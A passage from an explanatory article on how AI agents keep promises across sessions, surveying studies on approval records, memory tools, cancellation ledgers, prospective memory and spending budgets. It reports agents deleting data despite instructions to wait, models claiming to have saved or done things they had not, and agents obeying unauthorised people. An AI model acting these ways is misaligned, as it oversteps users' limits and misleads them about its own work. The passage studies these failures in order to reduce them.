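Another weakness is that the list only grows. Suppose Yue had approved the deletions and a later compaction had dropped her approval. The list would still have contained "don't action until I tell you to", so an obedient agent would have stopped and asked again. That is a safer mistake than deleting an inbox, but to support full compliance, the list must also record when an instruction ends.

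Neither remedy can make an agent obey, as the 13 sessions with a restated instruction show. In that experiment, the delete tool worked whenever the agent called it. Like the monitor that enforces the Chinese Wall, the software could instead have blocked the tool, in this case until the user pressed a button. The record of approval would then be outside the agent, so the agent could not forget or ignore it.

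### What a session that starts blank can carry over

Compaction leaves the agent a summary, but many AI systems start each new session with nothing from the last one. In Goldman's article, Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, described memory in many agents as "either nonexistent or fragile".

Every session uses the same trained model, so developers can train in any commitment that doesn't change between sessions, such as never revealing customers' private data, waiting for approval when someone has asked for it, and not promising what the system can't deliver. Chen's results for built-in norms suggest that such commitments hold up fairly well when the written rule is no longer in the context.

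A model can't learn from training that it promised Alice a meeting room this morning or that it has already spent €40 of a €100 budget. The model doesn't change between sessions, so it can't store what happened in them. Like the absent-minded driver, who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit, an agent that starts a new session without a record can't tell what it has already done. It can still keep a limit that only has to hold on average.

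To keep most promises, a system therefore needs both training and a record of what it promised. The training makes it check the record and honour what it finds.

### Can one session bind the next?

An agent can commit a later session to something only by leaving something behind, such as a note that session will read or a scheduled task that will start it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning," to test whether AI systems do this when they make promises.

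A reply could fail in three ways. The system could promise something that it had no means of doing, claim to have done something it hadn't, or make a promise it could have kept without using the tool that would make it real. The table shows how often four small open models failed:

| What the system could use | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 46% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 33% |
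| Basic tools and a memory for later sessions | 29% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to staff | 24% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 15% |

The automatic checker that produced these figures was too strict in some cases. After allowing for that, Tang and colleagues estimate that the failure rate without tools is at least 31.5%.

Models with a memory tool didn't always use it. In 10% of replies from these systems, the model said it had saved the user's preference but hadn't called the tool. The preference would be missing from the next session, and the user would have no reason to repeat it.

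Without tools, the frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4% of its replies. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. With a scheduler, it often asked a question before setting anything up, and it made about 1% of its promises without the necessary call.

One simple remedy is to tell the model that it runs only when a user writes and remembers nothing afterwards. This cut the failure rate of small models without tools from 46% to 25%, because they replaced false promises with honest refusals. It made no difference to systems with a scheduler, because telling a model that it will forget doesn't make it set a reminder.

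An agent that reads a genuine record of a promise made in an earlier session could still decide afresh whether to keep the promise, as a central bank can at each review of its strategy. The promise carries over only if the agent's developers have trained it to treat such records as its own commitments, rather than just as information about the past.

### Knowing whether a promise is still open

An agent also has to update its record correctly. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed six models in a simulated team chat. In a typical case, the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final. Someone then cancels the request, and a few messages later the agenda is final.

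If Alice cancels, the assistant should not book the room. If a colleague cancels without her authority, it should still book the room or ask her first. An assistant that never dropped a promise would always handle the colleague's cancellation correctly, but it would also book the room after Alice cancelled, so the researchers measured both errors.

The smaller models tended to lose track of Alice's cancellation. Qwen3.5-9B booked the room anyway in 69% of runs, often only a few turns after acknowledging the cancellation. The larger models kept track of the conversation but accepted cancellations from the wrong people. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same family, never booked the room after Alice cancelled, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague told it directly not to bother. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%.

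The agents were less likely to obey the wrong person when they had a note listing what they owed to whom. However, the note made three of the smaller models more likely to keep a promise after Alice had released them from it, because it still listed the promise as open. Adding a line that recorded her release cut this error by more than half for most of the models that made it. The coffee robot's flag has to clear for the same reason.

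Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep their own ledgers. For four of them, this nearly eliminated bookings made after Alice or someone she had authorised had cancelled. Such bookings fell from 53% of runs to 4% for Gemma-4-12B, for example. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote the cancellations down but often booked the room anyway.

The ledgers also introduced a new problem, because a model that makes a wrong entry can break its promise by following it. When the models weren't told who may cancel, they recorded unauthorised cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs and then acted on them.

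Combining the ledger with a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel gave the best results. GPT-6-luna handled 49% of cases correctly with the policy alone, 43% with the ledger alone and 83% with both. With both, the model had instructions for updating its memory and a place to store the result.

### Acting at the right time and within a budget

An agent with an accurate record of its promises still has to notice when one falls due. Psychologists call this *prospective memory*, and *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) divides it into forming an intention, retaining it, starting to act on it and carrying it out. An agent can form and retain an intention but still fail to act on it when the promise is due.

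*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether AI agents can watch for the right time to do earlier tasks while carrying on with other activities over a simulated week. It covers eight models, each in eight configurations. The best, a GPT-5.4 agent, reached an F1 score of 65%, a measure that is high only if an agent does most of the tasks that are due and few that aren't. No single strategy worked best for every model.

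Long stories pose a similar problem, because a storyteller has to stay consistent with what it has already established and work towards events it has committed to. The agents in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) kept an explicit list of facts and commitments. But when the test introduced deliberately disruptive events, only 42% of the stories told by the best model, GPT-5.2, were still intact after 20 turns. Newer models may do better, but this is further evidence that a written list isn't enough by itself.

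To stay within a spending limit, an agent must track what it has spent and estimate what the rest of the job will cost. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to estimate at each step how much more they would need, and to warn the user if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. Skill at the tasks was only weakly correlated with skill at estimating (about 0.35).

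Showing an agent its remaining budget helps if the agent has learned how to use that information. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that saw both their total and remaining budgets, as in the pendulum experiments, and were rewarded in training for succeeding within budget. Agents trained with the better reward schemes kept to their limits on steps, tokens and paid requests more often than agents trained only to complete the task. They also did better with budget sizes they hadn't seen in training.
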